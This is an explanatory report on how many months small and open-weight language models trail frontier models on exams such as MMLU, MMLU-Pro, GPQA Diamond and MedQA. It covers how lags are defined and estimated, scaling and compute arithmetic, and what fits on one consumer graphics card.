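# How long small and open-weight models take to match frontier exam scores

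## The exams, the models and how a lag is defined

The lag of small and open-weight language models is the time between a frontier model first reaching an exam score and a small or openly released model matching it. A language model is a program that continues text. A frontier model is one whose score, at its release, is the best anyone has reached or close to it. Researchers mostly measure the lag on multiple-choice exams, which have a fixed answer key and results going back to 2020.

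The lag matters because it affects who controls access to a capability. Outsiders can use closed models only through the developer's own service, if at all. While only these models reach a given score, a few companies decide who may use the capability behind it, and they can withdraw access. Once an open-weight model reaches that score, anyone with the hardware can run it, and the release can't be undone.

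### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It reads text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. A rule of thumb ties these quantities together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

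The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, lists 7.1 × 10²⁴ training operations for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Dividing by 6 and by the parameter count gives a training text of about 37 trillion tokens. For "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for any one token, the rule counts only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion active. Epoch AI lists 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for it, about a third less than for Qwen3-32B, even though it takes up far more memory.

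### "Open-weight" and "small" are different properties

A model is open-weight if its developer makes the core parameters public, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's overview of its work on the subject. The licence may still forbid some uses, such as commercial ones.

"Small" refers to parameter count, and a model can be small, open-weight or both. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is open-weight but has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ it lists for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-5 nano is the smallest version of GPT-5 and is closed. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, is both small and open-weight.

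People conflate small models with open-weight models partly because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. When Epoch AI compared small models with the frontier in August 2025, its table of frontier models listed a parameter count only for GPT-4 (1.8 trillion). Nearly all the evidence on small models is therefore about small *open-weight* models. Because these are a subset of all open-weight models, their lag cannot be shorter than the lag of open-weight models in general on the same exam, with the same models tested.

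There is no agreed cut-off for "small" either. Epoch AI counted a model as small if it fit on one consumer graphics card, which meant up to 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and later up to 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090.

### The exams

MMLU has the longest record. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Because this material was online before the test existed, it may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

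Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, and unspecialised people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 percent. The expert score of 89.8 percent is partly an estimate, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had it and made "an educated guess" where they did not. In 2020 the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 percent, while the versions with 13 billion or fewer did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters but extra training on other question-answering sets, scored higher than the largest GPT-3, at 48.9 percent.

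By 2024, frontier scores on MMLU had almost stopped rising. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored only 87.4 percent fourteen months later. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected that wrong or unanswerable questions were part of the reason, and they built a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Most questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so guessing yields about 11 percent. GPT-4o scored 72.6 percent on the new test.

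To make MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight open-weight models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on the old MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. Because this removed questions on which small models did well, MMLU-Pro probably puts the small models of early 2024 at a greater disadvantage than MMLU does, for a reason that has little to do with what they know.

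GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives human scores of 65 percent for people who have or are working towards a doctorate in the field, and 34 percent for skilled outsiders who spent over half an hour per question with web access. Those scores are for the full set, but most lag studies use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. Rescoring the same people on Diamond would give biased scores, because their answers determined which questions were included.

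Diamond's small number of questions is a weakness. Each question is worth half a point, and a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions. At the same score, the standard error is 1.4 points for MedQA's test questions and 0.4 for MMLU's.

MedQA, the medical exam, was introduced by Jin, Pan and colleagues in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). They collected 12,723 English questions from professional medical board exams, plus larger sets in Chinese, and their best method answered 36.7 percent of the English questions correctly. A typical question, of the kind reproduced in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), describes a 65-year-old man with hypertension, lists his drugs, pulse and blood pressure, mentions a heart murmur and asks for the most likely cause. Models usually answer the 1,273 questions in the test set,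 in a version with four options.

| Exam | Questions | Options | Guessing | Human scores | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 (test portion) | 4 | 25% | 34.5% unspecialised; 89.8% expert (estimate) | none |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | about 11% | none in common use | none |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | 34% outsiders, 65% experts, both on the full GPQA set | none |
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 (test portion) | usually 4 | 25% | about 87% for USMLE candidates at the 95th percentile | 60%, by convention |

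Only MedQA closely resembles an exam with a real pass mark, the USMLE, which doctors take to get a licence in the United States. The 60 percent mark is a widely repeated approximation of the share of correct answers a candidate needs to pass. The examiners set the actual standard on a scaled score that adjusts for the difficulty of each version of the exam. MedQA is a collection of exam-style questions rather than one of those versions, so a model that scores 60 percent on it has reached a conventional mark but has not passed the USMLE. The mark is also modest, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that candidates at the 95th percentile score around 87 percent. On MMLU, 60 percent has no official meaning and is a convenient threshold well above guessing and well below expert scores.

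### First crossings

The basic event is the first crossing: the date on which the first model of a given kind reaches a given score. Write F(s) for the date on which the frontier first reached score s, and O(s) for the date on which an open-weight (or small) model first did. The lag at that score is

L(s) = O(s) − F(s)

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, applies this to 17 tests. On most of them, it sets thresholds every 5 points and records which model crossed each one first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, came out on 12 September 2024 and crossed several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

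The subtraction is easy. The dates and scores that go into it are less so.

The length of a lag depends on whether it is counted from the frontier model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add 3.8 months to the lag of an open-weight model that matched o3, nearly as much as the whole lag between o1-preview and R1. Most studies count from public release, which leaves out any time the company had the model before then.

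The exams also differ in who runs them. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times per model, while the commonly used MMLU scores come mostly from the developers, with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a model's MMLU score moves by 4 to 5 points across 24 styles of prompt (about 2 points on MMLU-Pro). With thresholds 5 points apart, a more favorable prompt can be enough to move a model across one.

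The first model to cross a threshold is only the first among those tested. If nobody ran a strong open-weight model on an exam, a later one is counted as the first to cross, and the lag looks too long. *How far behind are open models?* therefore drops a threshold when an untested model would probably have changed the result much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made those judgements, and the human researchers overruled some of them, always to restore a data point. The researchers also acknowledge a winner's curse, meaning that the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that had a lucky run. Exams usually cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky run, and the measured lag is somewhat too long.

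### Looking back and looking forward

Open models' 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 can be dated to September 2024, when the frontier reached the score, or to January 2025, when R1 caught up. Which date to use depends on the question being asked.

The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first reached the score of today's best open-weight model, and it can be calculated from existing data. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will take to match today's frontier. This is usually what people want to know, but for now it can only be forecast. If the lag stays constant, the two figures are the same. If open models are falling further behind, today's frontier will take longer to match than the backward-looking figure suggests.

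*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example based on a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Those 3.4 months are the backward-looking lag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 60, and the lag does not measure how long open models would need to gain the other nine points.

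Those nine points are unmatched thresholds, scores that frontier models have reached and open models have not. Their final lag is unknown because it is still growing. Leaving them out biases the average lag downward.

If the frontier crosses one new threshold a month, and open models match half of them after 4 months and the other half after 12, the true average lag is 8 months. But the average recorded lag for thresholds the frontier crossed less than a year ago would be only 4 months, because none of the 12-month lags would have ended yet. The error is worst for the most recent period, which is the one readers care about. Statisticians call the unfinished lags censored data, and the proper treatment is to record the lag for each unmatched threshold as "at least this long so far".

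*How far behind are open models?* avoids the problem by sticking to the backward-looking question and recording each lag under the release date of the open model that closed it, which makes its latest figure comparable with its earlier ones. If open models stopped improving, however, the method would record no new crossings and its last estimate would stay the same, while the actual lag grew by a day every day.

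### Score gaps and lags

Some comparisons report a score gap instead, the difference in points between the best frontier model and the best open-weight or small model on the same date. If open models follow the frontier's path with a delay, the two measures are linked:

score gap = speed of frontier progress × lag

An open model that is L months behind has the score the frontier had L months ago, so the gap between their scores is the frontier's gain over those L months. If the frontier's rate of improvement varied during that time, the relevant rate is the average.

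A score gap can be misleading when the frontier moves slowly, as it did on MMLU. The best scores rose by about one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. An open-weight model that matched GPT-4's 86.4 percent on the day GPT-4o came out would have trailed by only about one point, despite reaching that score fourteen months after GPT-4.

Gaps in months are also easier to compare across exams than gaps in points. GPT-4o came out five weeks after the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and beat it by 1 point on MMLU but by 9 on MMLU-Pro.

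The score gap can also widen without the lag getting longer, when frontier scores grow faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, grew almost twice as fast in the two most recent years it covered as in the two before. If the lag stayed the same, that faster growth would nearly double the score gap.

### Ways of estimating a lag

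Published estimates use threshold crossings, the distance between trend lines, or catch-up on an index. They can disagree by months about the same models.

The o1-preview example measures lag by threshold crossings. Each data point is a pair of named models with release dates, so a reader can check it. But the lag depends entirely on which models are recorded as first to reach a score, and a model can appear to be first because of a lucky run or because an earlier model was never tested.

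A trend-line study fits one line to the best frontier scores over time and another to the followers' best scores, then measures the gap between them in months. Epoch AI did this for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Each line uses every record-setting model in the period, so no single crossing affects the result much. But the lines may not be parallel. On LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the small models gained 125 rating points a year and the frontier models gained 80. The lag therefore shrank throughout the period, and an average distance between the lines describes the middle of the period better than the end.

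Catch-up on an index is measured with a composite score instead of a single exam. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score as of each calendar day and finds the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. It grows every day until a better open model appears, so a stall in open models is visible immediately, unlike in a record of crossings.

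Two features of the rule shorten the lag. It counts an open model as caught up even when its score is slightly lower, as long as the difference is statistically hard to detect. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six. The rule also seems to measure from a later date. Read literally, it measures from when the frontier moved past the matched level, whereas a first-crossing lag is measured from when the frontier first reached it. If a closed model leads for three months before a better one replaces it, and an open-weight model equals its score seven months after the closed model's release, the first-crossing lag is seven months. The day-by-day rule gives a lag of four months on the day the open model comes out.

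## Model size needed to pass 60 percent on MMLU

The best-known figure for how fast small models catch up comes from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). It reports that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed 60 percent with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. The journalist Nicola Jones repeated the comparison in Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), where she credited better algorithms and wrote that a modern model could match one 100 times larger from two years earlier.

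The 3.8 billion holds up. The 540 billion does not, because DeepMind had a much smaller model above 60 percent before Google announced PaLM.

### The starting point in 2022

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla in March 2022, about a week before PaLM. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and scored 67.6 percent. The model size needed to pass 60 percent fell 18-fold from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini. Stanford HAI left Chinchilla off its chart of the smallest models above 60 percent, although the next page of the chapter lists both Chinchilla and PaLM as Google models from 2022.

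Chinchilla also soon lost the record, to a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters. That model first scored 55.1 percent, but PaLM-cont, which Google trained for longer, reached 62.8 percent the same year, according to scores collected in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Measured from 62 billion parameters, the fall in size is 16-fold. Some closed models may have been smaller still, so "smallest" here means the smallest of known size. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, for example, scored 77.4 percent, but OpenAI has not published its size.

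Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0 percent. Stanford HAI's criterion, a score "higher than 60%", excludes it. But the standard error on MMLU is about 0.4 points, so Gopher's true score could be on either side of 60 percent.

| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | MMLU score | Weights |
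|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 | 60.0% | closed |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 67.6% | closed |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 | 69.3% | closed |
| PaLM-cont 62B | 2022 | 62 | 62.8% | closed |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 | 63.4% | open |
| Llama 2 34B | July 2023 | 34 | above 60%, per Stanford HAI | not released |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 | 61.7% | open |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 | 68.8% | open |
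| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 1.5 | about 61%, per Alibaba | open |

PaLM was never the smallest model to have passed 60 percent, and LLaMA-65B was the smallest only among open-weight models. The last row is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is smaller than Phi-3-mini and has 47 times fewer parameters than Chinchilla.

LLaMA-65B, which Meta released to researchers, passed 60 percent 11 months after Chinchilla. Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI that fits on a consumer graphics card, passed it 18 months after Chinchilla, and Phi-3-mini, which runs on a phone, passed it after 25 months. Counting Gopher as the first model to pass 60 percent would add nearly four months to each lag.

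### How firm the scores are

Developers usually test models on MMLU "five-shot", with five solved questions before the one the model has to answer. Rae and colleagues began Gopher's prompt by stating that a highly knowledgeable AI was answering questions on the subject being tested. The solved examples and the new question followed, and they took as Gopher's answer whichever of "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)" it gave the highest probability of coming next. Under this method a model cannot decline to answer or go off topic.

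Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LLaMA-65B were raw text predictors when their developers tested them, whereas Microsoft had already trained Phi-3-mini to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Such training raises MMLU scores. Touvron and colleagues gained 5.5 points by briefly training LLaMA-65B on instructions, and Google gained 3.3 points on PaLM-cont. If Phi-3-mini benefited as much, it would have scored between 63 and 66 percent without the extra training, still above the 60 percent threshold.

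In the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft tested Phi-3-mini and its rivals with the same internal tool and procedure. The 61.7 percent for Mistral 7B comes from those tests. Google's Gemma 7B scored 63.6 percent, while Microsoft's earlier Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell short of 60 percent at 56.3. Microsoft also found that putting two hash signs before each question improved Phi-3-mini's results on many benchmarks, but it left them out of the test prompts.

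Stanford HAI did not rerun the tests. It assumes that the scores companies report are accurate, but acknowledges that some companies use unusual prompts and that outsiders have sometimes measured lower scores than the developer did. Wang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can move an MMLU score by 4 or 5 points. A drop of that size would still leave PaLM, Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini above 60 percent, since they all passed by more than 7 points. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B passed by less than 2 points, so a less favorable prompt could put either of them below 60 percent.

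PaLM, Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini all passed 60 percent by a wide margin, scoring 68 to 69 percent, so the 142-fold and 18-fold figures measure the drop in the size needed to score about 68 percent. A smaller model could have reached 60 percent in 2022 if anyone had trained one of the right size.

Google trained PaLM in only three sizes. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 25.4 percent, no better than guessing. Touvron and colleagues list the 62-billion version at 53.7 percent in one table and 55.1 percent in another. A straight line from the lower figure to the 540-billion version's score, with size on a logarithmic scale, crosses 60 percent at about 150 billion parameters. This crude estimate suggests that a model much smaller than the largest PaLM could have passed 60 percent, even with Google's methods of early 2022.

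### Compute fell much less than size

A smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, because its developer may have trained it on more text. The rule from the previous section (6 × parameters × tokens) can be used to compare training compute. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) gives PaLM's token count as 780 billion in its entry on PaLM-E, a later model built on PaLM. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens.

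PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Phi-3-mini: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² operations

PaLM has 142 times as many parameters as Phi-3-mini, but Phi-3-mini was trained on 4.2 times as much text, so training compute fell only about 34-fold between the two. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, it fell only about 8-fold.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
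|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | 1.4 | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 3.3 | 868 | 7.5 × 10²² |

The rule is accurate enough for this purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, 14 percent above the figure in the table.

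The choice of starting model also changes the apparent speed of progress. The compute used to score about 68 percent halved roughly every five months from PaLM to Phi-3-mini, but every eight months when measured from Chinchilla. Estimates based on many models, which a later section covers, depend less on such choices.

### Why PaLM was so large

The rise in tokens per parameter, shown in the table, explains most of the fall in size. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger. For ten times the compute, it called for a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore trained most large models of 2020 and 2021 on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

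Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They described the result with a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the trained models.

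For a fixed amount of compute, the formula gives the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. They attributed the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

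Chinchilla tested the new advice. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. In PaLM-cont, longer training also raised a 62-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 62.8 percent, which took it past 60 percent without adding parameters.

The best balance is about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives from Chinchilla. At that ratio, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², of compute. By this formula, the best model size for PaLM's compute was about 145 billion parameters, and PaLM was 3.7 times that size.

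Phi-3-mini departs from the balance in the opposite direction. The best size for its compute would have been about 25 billion parameters, and it is 6.6 times smaller. The 142-fold reduction then splits into three factors:

142 ≈ 3.7 × 5.8 × 6.6

The factor of 3.7 corrects for PaLM being too large for its compute, and the factor of 6.6 comes from Microsoft's choice to train a small model for longer. Only the factor of 5.8 comes from the drop in compute needed for the score, because compute fell 34-fold and the best model size falls with the square root of compute. Chinchilla was not oversized, so the 18-fold reduction from it splits into 2.8 for lower compute and the same 6.6 for longer training. The split is approximate, because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss rather than MMLU errors, and the best ratio may differ for Microsoft's training text. But it shows that the record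 for the smallest model mostly reflects how developers chose to divide their compute between parameters and text.

Training a model smaller than the compute-optimal size wastes some training compute. Touvron and colleagues argued that this is worth it for a model that many people will use, since a smaller model needs less compute to produce each word. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, whereas the Chinchilla recommendation for a 10-billion-parameter model was 200 billion. In the loss formula, however, extra text shrinks only the third term, so the loss of a model with N parameters can never fall below E + A / N^α on the same kind of data.

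Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered the size record for passing 60 percent. Alibaba reported a training set of 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 series. If the 1.5-billion-parameter version was trained on all of it, its training took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as for the larger Phi-3-mini.

The quality of the training text also affects scores. Chinchilla scored 4 points higher than LLaMA-65B, although the two models were nearly the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens with nearly the same compute. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the reason was the amount of books and academic papers in the training data, which was 177 gigabytes for LLaMA and up to 2 terabytes for Chinchilla. Microsoft attributed Phi-3-mini's results entirely to its data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other language models. The 7.5 × 10²² operations don't include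 the compute those other models used to filter and write the text, so the true reduction in compute since 2022 is smaller than calculated.

### What the smaller size saves

The 142-fold difference in size reflects the savings in running a model much better than the savings in training it. The arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters, so Phi-3-mini needs about 1/142 as much as PaLM. It also needs far less memory. PaLM's weights take up more than a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Microsoft compressed Phi-3-mini to 1.8 gigabytes and ran it offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens per second. The savings in running a model matter more for the spread of capability, because only the developer has to train the model, while every user needs hardware that can run it.

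Prices fell even faster. Stanford HAI tracked what customers paid for a model that scored just over 60 percent on MMLU, roughly the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Scientific American reported that the price fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold drop in 23 months. On average, the price halved every three months or slightly less.

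A model's price depends on its size, but also on the hardware, how efficiently the provider shares that hardware among customers, and the profit or loss the provider accepts. Better hardware probably explains only a small part of the drop. Stanford HAI estimated that hardware energy efficiency improved by about 40 percent a year, and if costs fell at the same rate, that would account for a factor of about 2. The rest could come from smaller models, better software or stronger competition, and the price series does not show how much each contributed. The series also does not measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, since closed models can become cheap too.

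### What a score of 60 percent means

Lucky guesses make up part of a score of 60 percent. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of MMLU's questions and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that can answer 47 percent of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest would score about 60 percent on average. Real models also rule out some options without being sure of the right one, so the 47 percent figure is a rough guide. Guessing also hides progress among the weakest models. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 25 percent, the same as random guessing, and a somewhat better model of that size might have done so too.

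Errors in the answer key have a smaller effect at 60 percent than near the top of the scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), reviewers found 2 percent of the questions in MMLU's mathematics portion invalid, compared with 42 percent in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 2 percent of the keys wrong, a model recorded at 60 percent would score at most about 61 on a corrected test. If the rate across all of MMLU were three times as high, the corrected score would be at most 64. The errors affect every model near the threshold in much the same way, so they hardly change which one crossed first. At the higher error rate, a model that knew every answer would lose 6 points.

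An average of 60 percent can also hide large differences between subjects, so two models with the same average may have different strengths. Gopher scored 84 percent in sociology and 64 percent in professional medicine, but 25 percent in abstract algebra and 24 percent in high-school mathematics, no better than guessing.

Contamination is harder to rule out. Rae and colleagues removed text resembling test questions from Gopher's training data, but only for tests they considered older than their dataset, and MMLU was not one of them. They reported the MMLU score rather than retrain the model. The questions had more chances to enter later models' training data, because MMLU had been public for longer and those models were trained on more text, 11 times as much as Gopher in the case of Phi-3-mini. If contamination raised later scores more than earlier ones, the model size needed to pass 60 percent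 has fallen less than the scores suggest.

A small model can legitimately match a large one on MMLU and still be worse at recalling facts. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-3-mini scored 68.8 percent on MMLU, close to the 71.4 percent of a GPT-3.5 version from late 2023. On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts without a list of options, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8. Mistral 7B scored 7 points lower than Phi-3-mini on MMLU but 8 points higher on TriviaQA. Microsoft attributed Phi-3-mini's weakness to a model of its size lacking the capacity to store so many facts, and suggested connecting it to a search engine.

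Small models have kept improving since then, though comparisons now use newer tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, a score of 15 on its index, the same as its estimate for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. It found the smaller model weaker in knowledge, coding and work with long texts.

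## Graduate science questions and models that run on one consumer graphics card

Sixty percent on MMLU is a fixed and fairly low target. The most detailed evidence on how small models compare with a moving frontier on harder exams is an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. Epoch AI compared the best models anywhere with the best that a person could run at home on one gaming graphics card, and concluded that a card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

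### What fits on one card

A graphics card runs a model at full speed only if the whole model fits in the card's own memory. Epoch AI added up three items:

memory = weights + key-value cache + overhead

The weights are the model's parameters. Epoch AI assumed home users compress them to about 4 bits each, which in practice takes 0.54 bytes per parameter. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't recompute them for every new token. It grows with the length of the text, and Epoch AI allowed 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 billion bytes each) for 8,000 tokens. The overhead is the memory the software needs to run, about 2 GiB.

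Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about 22.4 GiB by Epoch AI's conversion. A model with 27 billion parameters just fits:

13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB

Epoch AI rounded this up to a limit of 28 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 40 billion.

Compressing the weights seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. LM Market Cap's *Gemma-4-31B-IT-NVFP4* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 84.05 percent for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B and 84.3 percent for the full-precision original, a difference of about half a question out of 198.

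The cache is a bigger problem. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would enlarge the cache to about 15 GiB. A 32-billion-parameter model would then need about 33 GiB, more than an RTX 5090 has, and the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. Most of the small models that set GPQA Diamond records in 2025 were reasoning models with 32 or 33 billion parameters, so by Epoch AI's calculation they fit on the card only when their answers are short. Epoch AI acknowledges that its limits are somewhat high for long texts, but adds that there are ways to shrink the cache.

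Mixture-of-experts models are also at a disadvantage because all their weights must fit on the card. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, but the card has to hold all 31 billion. Home users can get around the limit by keeping part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs considerably slower. Epoch AI estimated that allowing such compromises would shorten the lag modestly.

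### Trend lines and average lags

To find the best small models, Epoch AI searched Artificial Analysis's results and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in February 2025. It preferred Artificial Analysis's measurements, then Epoch's own, and used developers' figures only as a last resort because they tend to be slightly higher. It left out some potentially important models because nobody had published a score. Epoch used only its own runs for the frontier scores on GPQA Diamond, so the small-model and frontier scores in that comparison come mostly from different testers.

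Epoch AI then fitted straight trend lines to both groups' record scores and averaged the distance between them. It also tried S-shaped curves, which suit a percentage better because they level off before 100, and got very similar results. It estimated the uncertainty in the slopes by randomly resampling the data 500 times and refitting the lines each time, but it published no uncertainty range for the lags.

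| Measure | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 months |

The agreement between the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. However, Epoch AI's data on when models first reached particular scores do support the MMLU-Pro figure. Small models lagged frontier models by 6.6 months in reaching 70 percent, 8.5 months in reaching 75 percent and 7.3 months in reaching 80 percent.

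The start of the GPQA Diamond line is less reliable. The earliest small model, Mistral 7B, scored 18 percent on a test where guessing yields 25. In a separate set of runs, Epoch AI instructed each model to end its reply with a line giving the letter of its answer. Mistral 7B scored 14 percent and Yi-1.5-34B, a much larger model, scored 6. Both probably failed to give an answer in the required form on many questions. Such scores are a poor measure of scientific knowledge, but they pull down the early end of the small models' line and make their lag in 2023 look longer.

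Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws a policy conclusion from the finding, that any capability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. The exam scores alone can't support a claim that broad. According to the original study, developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

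### GPQA Diamond, threshold by threshold

Epoch AI's tables can also be used to find the models behind the average, which are the first to reach each threshold. The table below lists them, along with the first open-weight model of any size to reach each threshold. Scores are in brackets, and lags are in months.

| Threshold | Frontier | Small model | Lag | Open-weight, any size | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
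| 40% | GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 (42) | Qwen2.5-32B, Sep 2024 (47) | 10.4 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (42) | 6.0 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 (54) | QwQ-32B-Preview, Nov 2024 (56) | 5.3 | Llama 3.1-405B, Jul 2024 (51) | 1.1 |
| 60% | o1-mini, Sep 2024 (60) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Jan 2025 (62) | 4.3 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 (72) | 4.3 |
| 70% | o1, Dec 2024 (75) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, Jul 2025 (74) | 7.3 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 (72) | 1.5 |
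| 80% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 (84) | Qwen3.5-27B, Feb 2026 (84 to 86) | at most 11.0 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 (81) | 2.1 |

Across the four score thresholds from 40 to 70 percent, small models took an average of 6.8 months to match frontier models, and open-weight models of any size took 3.2. So roughly half of the small models' lag comes from having to fit on one card, and the rest is the time before anyone released an open model that scored as high. Four thresholds are too few to calculate the split precisely.

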